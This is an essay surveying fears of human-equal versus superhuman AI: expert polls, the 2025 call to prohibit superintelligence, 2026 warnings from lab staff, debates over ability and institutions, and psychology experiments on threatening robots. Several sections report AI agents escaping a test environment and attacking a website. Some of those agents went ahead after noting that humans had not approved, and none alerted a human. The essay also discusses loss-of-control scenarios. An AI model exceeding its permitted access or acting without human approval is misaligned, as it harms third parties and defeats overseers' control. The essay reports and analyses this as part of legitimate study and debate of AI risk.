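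In an online Q&A in January 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates distinguished two stages. At first machines would do many jobs without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. Gates was therefore fairly relaxed about machines replacing workers, which worries people who fear machines that equal us. None of the three added much to Good's or Bostrom's reasoning, but they made it respectable to discuss in public.

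### What experts expected

Experts were already divided in the early 1970s, when the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* as a forerunner of their own, which they carried out in 2012 and 2013.

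They invited 549 people and received 170 responses. To avoid arguments about the phrase "human-level", they asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent put the chance of such machines at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. They also asked how soon machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected a gap between the two stages, and few expected Good's explosion to happen almost at once.

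The answers differed widely between groups. Respondents from two conferences on AGI and its risks put the chance that machines would surpass us within thirty years of equalling us at 90%, while those from a list of the most-cited AI researchers put it at 50%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased.

Müller and Bostrom distinguished machines that equal us from machines that surpass us when they asked about timing, but not when they asked about harm. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the long-run impact would be bad or extremely bad, including 18% for an existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom present these figures as the expected impact of superintelligence, but the question asked respondents only to assume machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical human. Many respondents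 probably had superintelligence in mind, since the previous question was about it, but the figures don't show which kind of machine worried them.

### The call for a prohibition, October 2025

In 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, but named no particular kind of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project.

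The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories. The press release on the institute's website, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), also lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The number of signatures later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

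The institute defined superintelligence in two ways. The text above the statement describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while in the press release it need only outperform all humans at "most" of them. A machine that beat everyone at 60% of mental tasks and was useless at the rest would meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that we could neither understand nor control. But both definitions cover only performance, and loss of control is the conclusion that the four-step argument is meant to establish.

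Signatories also differed on what they had asked for. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Russell said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The conditions allow both readings because the statement doesn't say who decides when there is a consensus or how much public support is enough. Members of the US Congress have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*.

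The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence is about machines that surpass us, but some of the reasons given for it come from the fear of machines that equal us. The institute lists economic obsolescence and loss of dignity alongside loss of control and extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the statement, welcomed AI tools that cure diseases but asked whether AI also needs to "imitate humans", which a machine could do without surpassing us.

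### The warnings of September 2026

People inside the AI companies became much more outspoken in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They thought companies might be close to automating that research, and saw a real risk that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. On 6 September, Pachocki, one of the signatories, wrote in his own essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

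Two days later Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build "self-improving superintelligence" and of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

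In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal on outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Musk, who by then owned an AI company, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

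Many people suspect that such warnings are advertisements, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of arguing for a concentration of power in Anthropic. The suspicion fits Coxon less well, since he left after four months, two months before he would have received any stock. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, so his warning was about where the race would lead. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the enormous public reaction partly to the fact that "fear sells", which may well explain why the warning spread but has no bearing on whether Coxon was right.

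Those giving the warnings could also cite a new incident. In July OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share software. Some agents noted that humans had not approved their actions and went ahead anyway, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The incident supports the claim that a machine can have aims that differ from its makers' and may act on them. It is weaker evidence that people could not put things right, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that a more capable group with the same aims could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

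### Why clever people do not rule the world

Power among humans depends on wealth, position, trust and luck at least as much as on intelligence, so the cleverest people are often not in charge. Mathematicians do not run governments, for example, and many professors cannot get their way in their own departments.

But the gap between the cleverest person and the people around them is small compared with the gap between humans and gorillas. That person also has one body and needs sleep, and millions of others can combine against them. A machine could run as thousands of copies that work day and night. Superintelligence in the usual sense would also include skills that clever people often lack, such as persuading others and building alliances. The objection is partly right, since a machine with brilliant test scores but no grasp of politics might not gain much power.

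Companies and governments are a harder case for the argument, because they already outdo any single person at most mental work, yet people keep them more or less in check. But they are made up of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to the newspapers, as Coxon did. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after one led the way. WYSO reports that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

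### Why calculators did no harm

The argument about loss of control concerns machines that could understand the computer they run on, the people using it and a plan to shut it down. Machines have surpassed people at single tasks for centuries without people losing control of the world, which is reassuring about narrow machines. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but it cannot act on anything outside the game, so its opponent can turn it off. Experience with narrow machines is therefore weak evidence about machines with that broader understanding.

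It is better evidence for the policy that many signatories of the October statement want, which is to build powerful tools for particular problems but not superintelligence. That policy would keep much of the benefit if the danger comes from breadth. But some single skills, such as breaking into computers, are dangerous in themselves. The agents that Amodei fears would have to be very good at that skill and at working together, though they could be worse than an average person at most other things.

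## The case that the line is drawn in the wrong place

Some critics think most machines will be hard to classify as equal or superior to humans, because ability has no single scale on which a machine could reach our level and then pass it. For example, a group of AI agents that breaks into computers better than any person, but is worse than most people at everything else, neither equals humans nor surpasses them in the usual sense. Other critics argue that a machine that equalled us would soon surpass us, or that danger depends less on a machine's ability than on who uses it, what it can access and who monitors it.

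### Ten thousand equals

It takes decades to train one human expert, but once a company has trained an AI system, it can copy the system like any other file. Suppose the system is exactly as good as one expert, and the company runs 10,000 copies at 20 times human speed. If the copies work the same hours as a human expert, in a year they do 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 expert-years of work, as much as 5,000 experts do in forty-year careers. If an expert works 2,000 hours a year and the copies run for all 8,760, the total is about 876,000 expert-years.

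A machine that runs many copies of an expert-level mind only matches us by the usual definition, because no copy is cleverer than the expert. The essay *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* argues that what researchers call superintelligence is often just the same kind of mind with better resources and more speed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that even a single system would arguably be a form of superintelligence if it performed at expert level across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding that level at any of them. That is plausible, since nobody is an expert in law, surgery, chemistry and a hundred other subjects at once.

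But adding more minds does not always produce better thinking. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, and he won. Voting does not reliably pick out the best idea. Extra minds help much more when anyone can check the answer. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a copy that tries once will probably fail, but the chance that 10,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

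Copies of one system are not fully independent, though, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If three human experts each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong on one question in 1,000. Three identical copies may all be wrong on the same 10%.

The total also doesn't show the order in which the work has to happen. A single copy does 20 expert-years of work in a year. If a problem takes 100 expert-years of work and every step depends on the one before, solving it takes five years whether the company runs one copy or 10,000.

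Experiments limit the gain from faster thinking, just as they limit how fast machines could design better machines. If a new drug takes two years of research and eight years of trials, a machine that thinks 20 times faster would still need more than eight years to develop it. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on how fast AI could change the world, compares a chess program with a self-driving car. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of training because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's cars have taken about 20 years to develop because engineers have to test each stage in the field.

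The copies also cost money to run and take work to organise. At 2,000 hours each, 200,000 expert-years come to 400 million hours of work. If the compute for each hour costs $10, the bill is $4 billion a year. Ten thousand workers also form almost 50 million pairs, so they can't all consult each other, and someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. Imas and colleagues treat this as separate from how good each AI is. They call an AI "supercooperative" if the average output of a firm staffed only by AI grows without limit as the firm grows. Without that property, extra copies may not be worth having beyond a certain size.

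Robots with bodies gain much less from copying because each copy needs its own machine. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* puts the price of a Chinese humanoid at around $50,000, so 10,000 of them would cost about $500 million. Robots also typically take 3 to 10 times as long as humans to do a task, according to Epoch AI, although they can work 20 hours a day. At that rate, 10,000 robots would do the work of between 2,500 and about 8,300 people on eight-hour shifts.

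The argument is therefore strongest for work that people do on a screen and can check quickly, such as mathematics and programming. There, a system that matches one expert could surpass any human team almost as soon as it arrives, if its owner can afford the compute. The number of copies also affects whether people can keep control. A person could follow the reasoning of any one copy, as they could follow a colleague's. But if one auditor can check the work of ten experts, checking 200,000 expert-years of work takes 20,000 auditors. People could lose track of what the machines were doing even if no machine were cleverer than a person.

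### No single ladder

Talk of AI reaching human level and then passing it suggests a single scale of intelligence, with simple programs at the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence above them. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that such a scale exists. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Ranking minds by this ability requires deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and they think any such decision is arbitrary. Humans do well partly because humans choose the tests, and we would do worse on equally fair tests that measured performance in the sea.

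The choice of weights can decide which of two machines is better. Suppose machine A scores 90 at reasoning and 30 at careful handling, while machine B scores 50 and 60. If both skills count equally, A wins by 60 to 55. If handling counts double, B wins by about 57 to 50. Something like this happened on RoboDojo, a robotics test with 42 tasks. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra struggled with precise movements, but it briefly came top because it did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, and the test had enough of them. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that another model might have won if the test had included a couple more tasks that Astra was bad at.

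AI's results in 2026 are extremely uneven. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture linked to the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* contrasts this with robots that still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

In November 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis published a test in which language models steered a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model got five practice attempts at a task, could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra made no mistakes when it played a given melody on a toy piano, added numbers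 on an abacus or fitted parts onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

Whether a model like Astra is above, at or below human level depends on the task. It can read a book in seconds, it can play a simple tune on a toy piano as well as a person could, and it is worse than a child at putting socks in a drum.

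Much of the difficulty seems to come from the body. In another new test, Robots' Last Exam, nine models attempted 16 whole jobs in simulated places such as cafés, shops and warehouses. According to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, Fable 5.2 finished five of the jobs when it controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera. When the models had to control a simulated robot with two arms and ordinary joints, none of them finished a single job. Skill at running also doesn't imply skill with the hands. A humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres in under nine seconds in 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's world record, yet Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, reports that no robot can reliably do a household's laundry from start to finish.

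Instead of placing machines on a single ladder, one could compare them with people one ability at a time, as in the test that Burnell and colleagues propose. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recommends similar scales. Such scales make claims about single abilities much clearer, but they don't show when a machine as a whole has reached our level unless someone decides which abilities that requires.

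A more serious reply is that unevenness will matter less once the weakest skills are good enough. If a job has five steps that must all go right, a robot that manages four of them 99% of the time and the fifth 10% of the time completes the job on fewer than one attempt in ten. If engineers raise the fifth step to 95%, the robot completes the job 91% of the time. An onlooker would see a useless machine become a capable one, although only one of its skills had changed. Alex Gajewski, a robotics founder quoted by Hindustan Times, expects this to happen because, in his view, the intelligence needed to chain movements into complex tasks already exists. He thinks a robot able to assemble copies of itself is less than two years away.

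Machines are improving fast at some of their weak skills. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist set 15 everyday challenges, such as buttoning a shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years, but one company's robot completed 11 of them within months. In Anthropic's tests of robot control, its own models' score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview.

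However, doing something once is much easier than doing it all day. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) predicts that the remaining problems will take many years and perhaps decades to solve, since robots must also learn on the job, keep track of tasks that last for hours and be safe around people. The reasoning in the five-step example also supports this longer forecast, because a job of 100 steps, each with a 99% success rate, goes right only 37% of the time.

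Even if the optimists are right, a machine could go from obviously inferior to superior without ever being our equal, because by the time its worst skill has caught up with ours, its best skills may be far beyond us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with a related point, that a machine with a human-like mix of abilities need not come before superintelligence. People waiting for machines to equal us as a warning that they will surpass us may never get that warning.

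It also matters which skills are weak. A program that cannot fold a shirt may still be able to empty a bank account. The astronomer Martin Rees, in the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, wanted to use uneven ability as a safeguard by making sure that robots greatly surpass us at calculation but never become able to outwit us. This would protect people from losing control of the machines, but not from other people who use the machines to harm them.

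### Use, access and institutions

A program can ruin someone's life whether or not it is intelligent. If it decides loan applications badly and nobody can find out why, an applicant can lose a house. Many robotics researchers think public debate should concentrate on cases like this, and that fear of superior machines distracts from them.

In "Countering singularity sensationalism", a review of three books published in *Nature* in October 2015, the Berkeley engineering professor Ken Goldberg compared the fear that AI and robots would surpass human abilities with the "yellow peril", a racist term from the late nineteenth century, when many Americans feared that Chinese immigrants working in mines and on railways would take more of their jobs. He thought alarmist writing distracted people from a more realistic development he called "multiplicity", in which diverse groups of people and machines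 solve hard problems together. In one of the books, the engineer David Mindell supported this view by arguing that no machine works entirely on its own, because human intentions and assumptions go into all of them.

The comparison shows that a fear can be widespread and unjust. But the immigrants were people who competed for jobs as equals, so the comparison fits the fear of being matched better than the fear of being surpassed, which Goldberg was criticizing. It also can't show that a fear of machines is mistaken. People were wrong about the immigrants because of what the immigrants were like, and we can only learn what machines are like by examining them.

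Goldberg did look at them. He correctly predicted that clearing a dinner table would remain much harder for robots than precision welding. But he wrongly expected the excitement of 2015 to end in another slump, and he doubted that software would do programmers' work, which it now does on a large scale.

In 2009 a journalist asked Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, about a scientific meeting on robot ethics. They agreed that scientists behaving responsibly made a rather dull story, but that Sunday the paper ran it under the headline "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots". Winfield told this story about how such fears spread in his opening statement at a British Academy debate, published on Robohub as *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017). He called an out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy and said that people should worry about "present day rather unintelligent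 AIs" that judge loan applications, drive cars and control heating. He wanted to know whether these systems were safe and respected people's rights, and whether anyone could find out why they had made a bad decision.

His remedy was regulation modeled on aviation. People trust airliners, he argued, because the industry is highly regulated and investigators examine crashes openly. He suggested a similar authority for driverless cars, with its own accident investigators. This approach works well when others can learn from each accident. People who expect to lose control of a superior machine reply that nobody may be able to investigate afterward.

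Others who share Winfield's priorities put more weight on the intentions of the people using AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some humans using it to oppress and kill others. Vasilaki (2018), in *Worried about AI taking over the world?*, gives an example of harm without bad intentions. If a university trained a program to select engineering students using data on its past students, most of whom were men, the program might learn to associate engineering with men and reject women.

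These examples prove that a machine can do harm without matching us, let alone surpassing us, but not that a more capable machine would be no more dangerous. Winfield could leave that as a question for the pub in 2017, when the machines he had in mind could do very little. The position needed restating for much stronger AI, and two Princeton computer scientists did so.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) accepts that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but treats it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. The essay distinguishes new AI methods from the products that use them and from people's adoption of those products, which is slower. It predicts that the largest effects will take decades and that more and more of people's work will consist of controlling AI. It also warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters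 much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

In November 2026 the two joined Rishi Bommasani in founding a research organisation on this basis. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. People who take only the power seriously expect superintelligence to sweep the obstacles aside. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies think this way, and so, surprisingly, do some of the industry's fiercest critics. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing jobs and institutions.

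Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, and they use medicine as an example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic answers that the slow part has always been clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but then ask how to speed up testing and how its regulators would have to change.

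They apply the same thinking to danger. Making AI follow human aims is one of many defences, and the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down is safer from both a teenage hacker and a superintelligence. The main practical attraction of their view is that people can prepare without first agreeing on how capable AI will become.

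Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they are doubtful about work that nobody can easily check, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a verifiable result and on open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. They plan to repeat the trial with better models, so later results could prove them wrong.

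The obvious reply is that ability and institutions both matter, and that each makes the other matter more. A drunk cyclist mainly endangers the cyclist, while a drunk lorry driver endangers the whole street. Both are misusing a vehicle, but the lorry can do more damage. Most countries therefore regulate both drivers and vehicles, and set a harder test for driving a lorry. By the same reasoning, a criminal or an incompetent company can do more harm with a more capable AI, so institutions that were good enough for the last model may not be good enough for the next.

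Both sides can cite recent events at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its systems had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. Soon afterwards the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses such ratings. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, presents these events as a reason to fear much more capable machines. One could equally read them as an institutional failure, since even a precise measurement of a machine's level protects nobody unless someone has the job of acting on it.

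### Escapes from test environments

In 2026, AI systems that few people would call superintelligent left their developers' test environments. Critics like Winfield and Kapoor can treat these incidents as ordinary failures of engineering and management, in which someone gave the systems more access than they needed or did not watch them closely enough. The remedies are also ordinary: disconnecting the systems from the internet, limiting what each one can reach, and having outsiders investigate what went wrong. Waiting for superintelligence before taking these precautions would have done no good.

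People who fear superior machines conclude instead that more capable systems might find ways out that nobody has thought to close. The developers meant to contain these systems and failed, even though people were still cleverer than the systems in many ways, and a less capable program would not have found the way out.

Both accounts fit what has happened so far but lead to different predictions. If poor precautions were the main cause, escapes should become rarer as companies tighten access, even while the systems improve. If ability was the main cause, each new generation should need stricter precautions than the last, and eventually the precautions should stop working.

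## What experiments show about which robots people find threatening

To find out which machines frighten people, psychologists can change one thing about a machine, such as its face or its skill at chess, and ask people how they feel about it. Researchers have done this with looks, skill, independence and apparent feelings.

These experiments can also test whether people see machines that equal us mainly as a threat to what makes humans special (identity threat) and machines that surpass us mainly as a threat to jobs and safety (realistic threat).

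### An android that outperforms people

The 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They recruited 331 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 311 who finished and took long enough to have watched the film. Each person saw one of four versions of a four-minute film made to look like a documentary. Every version showed robots at work and included a one-minute interview with a robot. The interviewed robot was the android Geminoid HI-2 in two versions and the humanoid NAO in the other two, and both had the same recorded voice.

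The films also differed in what was said about robots' abilities. In one version of each robot's film, the robot and a narrator said that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at physical tasks such as weight-lifting and tennis and mental tasks such as chess and problem-solving. In the other version, they said only that robots could do these tasks. Viewers then rated the two threats from robots in general on scales from 1 to 7, and their support for robotics research on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were as follows.

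| What viewers saw and heard | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, robots outperform humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid, robots outperform humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Among people who saw the android, the claim of superiority raised realistic threat by 0.55 points and identity threat by 0.69. Among those who saw the humanoid, both scores were slightly lower with the claim than without it, but chance could easily explain the differences. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected the claim to raise threat on its own, but it did not. The android's looks had no clear effect on their own either, and without the claim the two robots produced nearly the same scores.

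Support for research followed a similar pattern. Among people who saw the android, the claim of superiority lowered support from 5.94 to 5.12. Among those who saw the humanoid, support was higher with the claim, but that difference could be due to chance. People may be willing to support research on very capable robots as long as the robots look mechanical.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that viewers see a highly capable humanoid as a useful device under human control. An android that outperforms people is harder to see that way, and people can no longer use looks or ability to tell humans and machines apart. Films such as *Blade Runner*, in which androids fight humans, may also have taught people to expect conflict. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

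The main experiment also reveals less about equal machines than it seems to, because nobody heard that robots were as good as humans. The comparison groups heard that robots could play chess, and had to guess how well. Many probably guessed that the robots were very good. In a pilot study, 85 other people who watched only the interview rated the robot's ability to do mental tasks such as chess and puzzles at about 6 out of 7 on average. The main experiment may therefore have compared viewers who assumed the robots were better than them with viewers who heard a narrator confirm it.

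The claim of superiority also combined physical and mental skills. People are used to machines that can lift more than they can, such as cranes, but a robot that solves problems better than they do might be new to them. The experiment cannot show whether people were worried by the physical claim, the mental claim, or only the two together.

The effects were also modest, with the particular combination of looks and claimed ability accounting for about 2% of the variation in each threat score. The experiment used only two robots, and they may have differed in ways other than how human they looked, such as how friendly or repulsive they seemed.

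### Looks that pass for human

Other researchers varied only the robots' looks, not their abilities. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, used photographs of mechanical robots, humanoids and androids. The mechanical robots included a snake-like one and a four-legged explorer used at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the androids included a copy of the novelist Philip K. Dick.

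In the first study, 182 people each saw pictures of one robot and rated their agreement with four statements about the damage it might do, such as that it seemed to lessen the value of human existence or that it would soon control humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. Since 4 was the neutral point, even people who saw an android tended to disagree with the statements.

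In the second study, 51 students rated all three kinds of robot. The average ratings were 2.78, 3.08 and 4.16 for expected damage, and 1.73, 2.72 and 4.47 for how far each kind blurred the boundary between humans and machines. The blurring ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in expected damage. This fits the idea that people fear androids because androids blur the boundary, but it does not prove it, since people who already dislike a robot may be more willing to agree with any complaint about it.

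Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors, such as people who call themselves vegetarians but eat meat. Groups tend to react harshly when they discover an impostor, because membership means less if anyone can pass as a member. An android could likewise make being human mean less, even without any intent to deceive.

In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with three groups of students, 182 people in all. Mechanical robots scored about 2 for expected damage in each study, humanoids about 2.6, and androids between 4.0 and 4.6. Giving a robot arms, legs and a face therefore added only about half a point, while making it look enough like a person to pass for one added another 1.4 to 2 points. This is good evidence that people fear machines that equal us, but only those that equal us in appearance.

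The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. People who see all three kinds of robot can tell what the researchers are comparing, which may exaggerate the differences. Ferrari and colleagues found a gap of 1.38 points between mechanical robots and androids when people rated all three kinds, but 1.04 when each person saw only one. The averages may also be too high for the population as a whole, because about 84% of the students in the follow-up were women, and women in Ferrari and colleagues' first study expected more damage from robots than men did.

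Photographs are also a poor guide to how people react to a robot in person. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study of 24 people who met an android from the Geminoid series, in which 45 of the 70 comments included positive feelings. But they cite a Japanese study that also found androids more threatening than humanoids, so the fear is not confined to the West, though Kaplan's comparison of the two cultures might suggest that it is.

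In the film experiment, by contrast, the android's looks made no clear difference unless viewers also heard that robots were superior. A likely reason is that Ferrari and colleagues asked about the robots in the pictures, while Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked about robots in general. Someone can find one android disturbing without changing their mind about all robots.

Ferrari and colleagues suggest marking androids with a tattoo or distinctive clothing so that people can tell them from humans. They doubt that this would be enough, because a marked android would still be a machine with a human body, and that mixture may itself disturb people.

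### Machines with minds and goals of their own

A machine can look exactly like a person without having a mind, so the android studies do not directly test the fear of an equal mind. Ferrari and colleagues checked whether people worried about androids because androids seemed to have minds. People were more willing to believe that an android could feel pain or joy (an average of 2.39 out of 7) than that a mechanical robot could (1.35). But these beliefs did not explain why people saw androids as more damaging.

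In the follow-up, Müller and colleagues asked how far people thought each robot could feel and how far it could think and control itself. They then tested whether these beliefs explained why some kinds of robot blurred the boundary with humans more than others. The beliefs helped to explain one of six comparisons in one study and three of six in the next. They point out that people may find it hard to imagine that a robot in a photograph has a mind, so these studies may be a weak test of whether perceived minds matter.

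Researchers can test the idea better by changing what people believe about a machine's mind. Müller and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Stein and Ohler, in which people in virtual reality watched two digital characters have an emotional conversation. Some viewers believed that humans controlled the characters, and others believed that a computer did, either from a script or autonomously. The characters seemed eeriest to people who believed they were autonomous AI. Stein and Ohler called this the "uncanny valley of mind", after a 1970 hypothesis that people like robots more as they look more human, but recoil from near-perfect copies.

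*Head and Heart* (Grundke, 2023) reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 people, that came closer to comparing equal and superior minds. People found robots that could read thoughts eerier than robots that could read emotions. Humans often read each other's emotions but cannot read thoughts, so this suggests that a robot is eerier when it surpasses people in a social skill than when it matches them. But thoughts are also more private than emotions, and people might object just as much to a human who could read them.

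People can also dislike machines that are less capable than they are. In two other experiments by Grundke, 559 and 396 people watched videos of a human harming a robot. They disliked robots that seemed incompetent, even though the human's attack made the robots fail. Grundke had expected them to dislike robots with more human-like minds.

Whether a robot acts independently seems to affect how threatening people find it more consistently than whether it seems to have feelings. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) found that describing a robot as autonomous raised both realistic and identity threat and increased support for halting robotics research, according to the summary in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025).

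Pauketat and colleagues then ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults to test independence separately from the capacity to feel. Participants read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion, which did calculations, solved problems and searched for information. In one version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind instead. In another, the breeze gave it intense pleasure and it stayed content for a long time. In other versions, it had both capacities or neither.

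The independent version of Corion made people see AI in general as more harmful in all three experiments that tested this. In the first, the increase was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Corion did the same office work in every version, so people became more worried without being told that it was better at its job. They may still have inferred that it was smarter, since they also thought the independent version had more of a mind.

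Describing an AI as able to feel made it seem more harmful in only one of three experiments. Participants in that experiment read about the feelings of an AI called Corion but were not told whether it was independent, and many seem to have assumed that it was. Reading about its feelings raised their ratings of its independence by about 37 points out of 100. When later experiments described the two capacities separately, feelings no longer made AI seem more harmful. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may have worried about the independence they had assumed. They also note that ChatGPT came out between the experiments, and that changes in the news could have altered people's reactions.

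Describing AI as having feelings mostly made people more willing to say that it deserves fair and respectful treatment, as did describing it as independent. A machine that seems to have an inner life may therefore arouse as much sympathy as fear.

However, independence had only a small effect on fear. In the first experiment, it raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but its effect on perceived harm was slight by comparison. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, it accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. It also did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments, which differs from the 2017 finding on robotics research.

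Independence is hard to assign to either fear, because a machine that chooses its own goals is more like a person, and so closer to being our equal, but is also harder to control. A machine's intelligence need not determine whether it has its own goals or waits for instructions.

### Losing to a machine

Most participants in these experiments only saw or read about a machine that did nothing to them. Someone who loses to a machine at a task learns of its superiority more personally.

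In one experiment on machines as colleagues, Grundke had 104 students work on 40 word puzzles with the robot NAO, which joined them in a video call. The partner who contributed more would have a better chance of winning €25. Regardless of how well they did, half the students were told that NAO had contributed 80% of the solutions, and the other half that they had contributed 80% themselves. The students then rated statements such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have". The average was 3.64 out of 7 among students told that NAO had contributed more and 2.56 among the others.

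The same small humanoid, NAO, caused no extra alarm when Yogeeswaran and colleagues' film presented it as superior. It was probably more threatening here because the students had lost to it themselves, at work they had reason to care about. The comparison was also starker, because one group heard that the robot was much better than them and the other that it was much worse.

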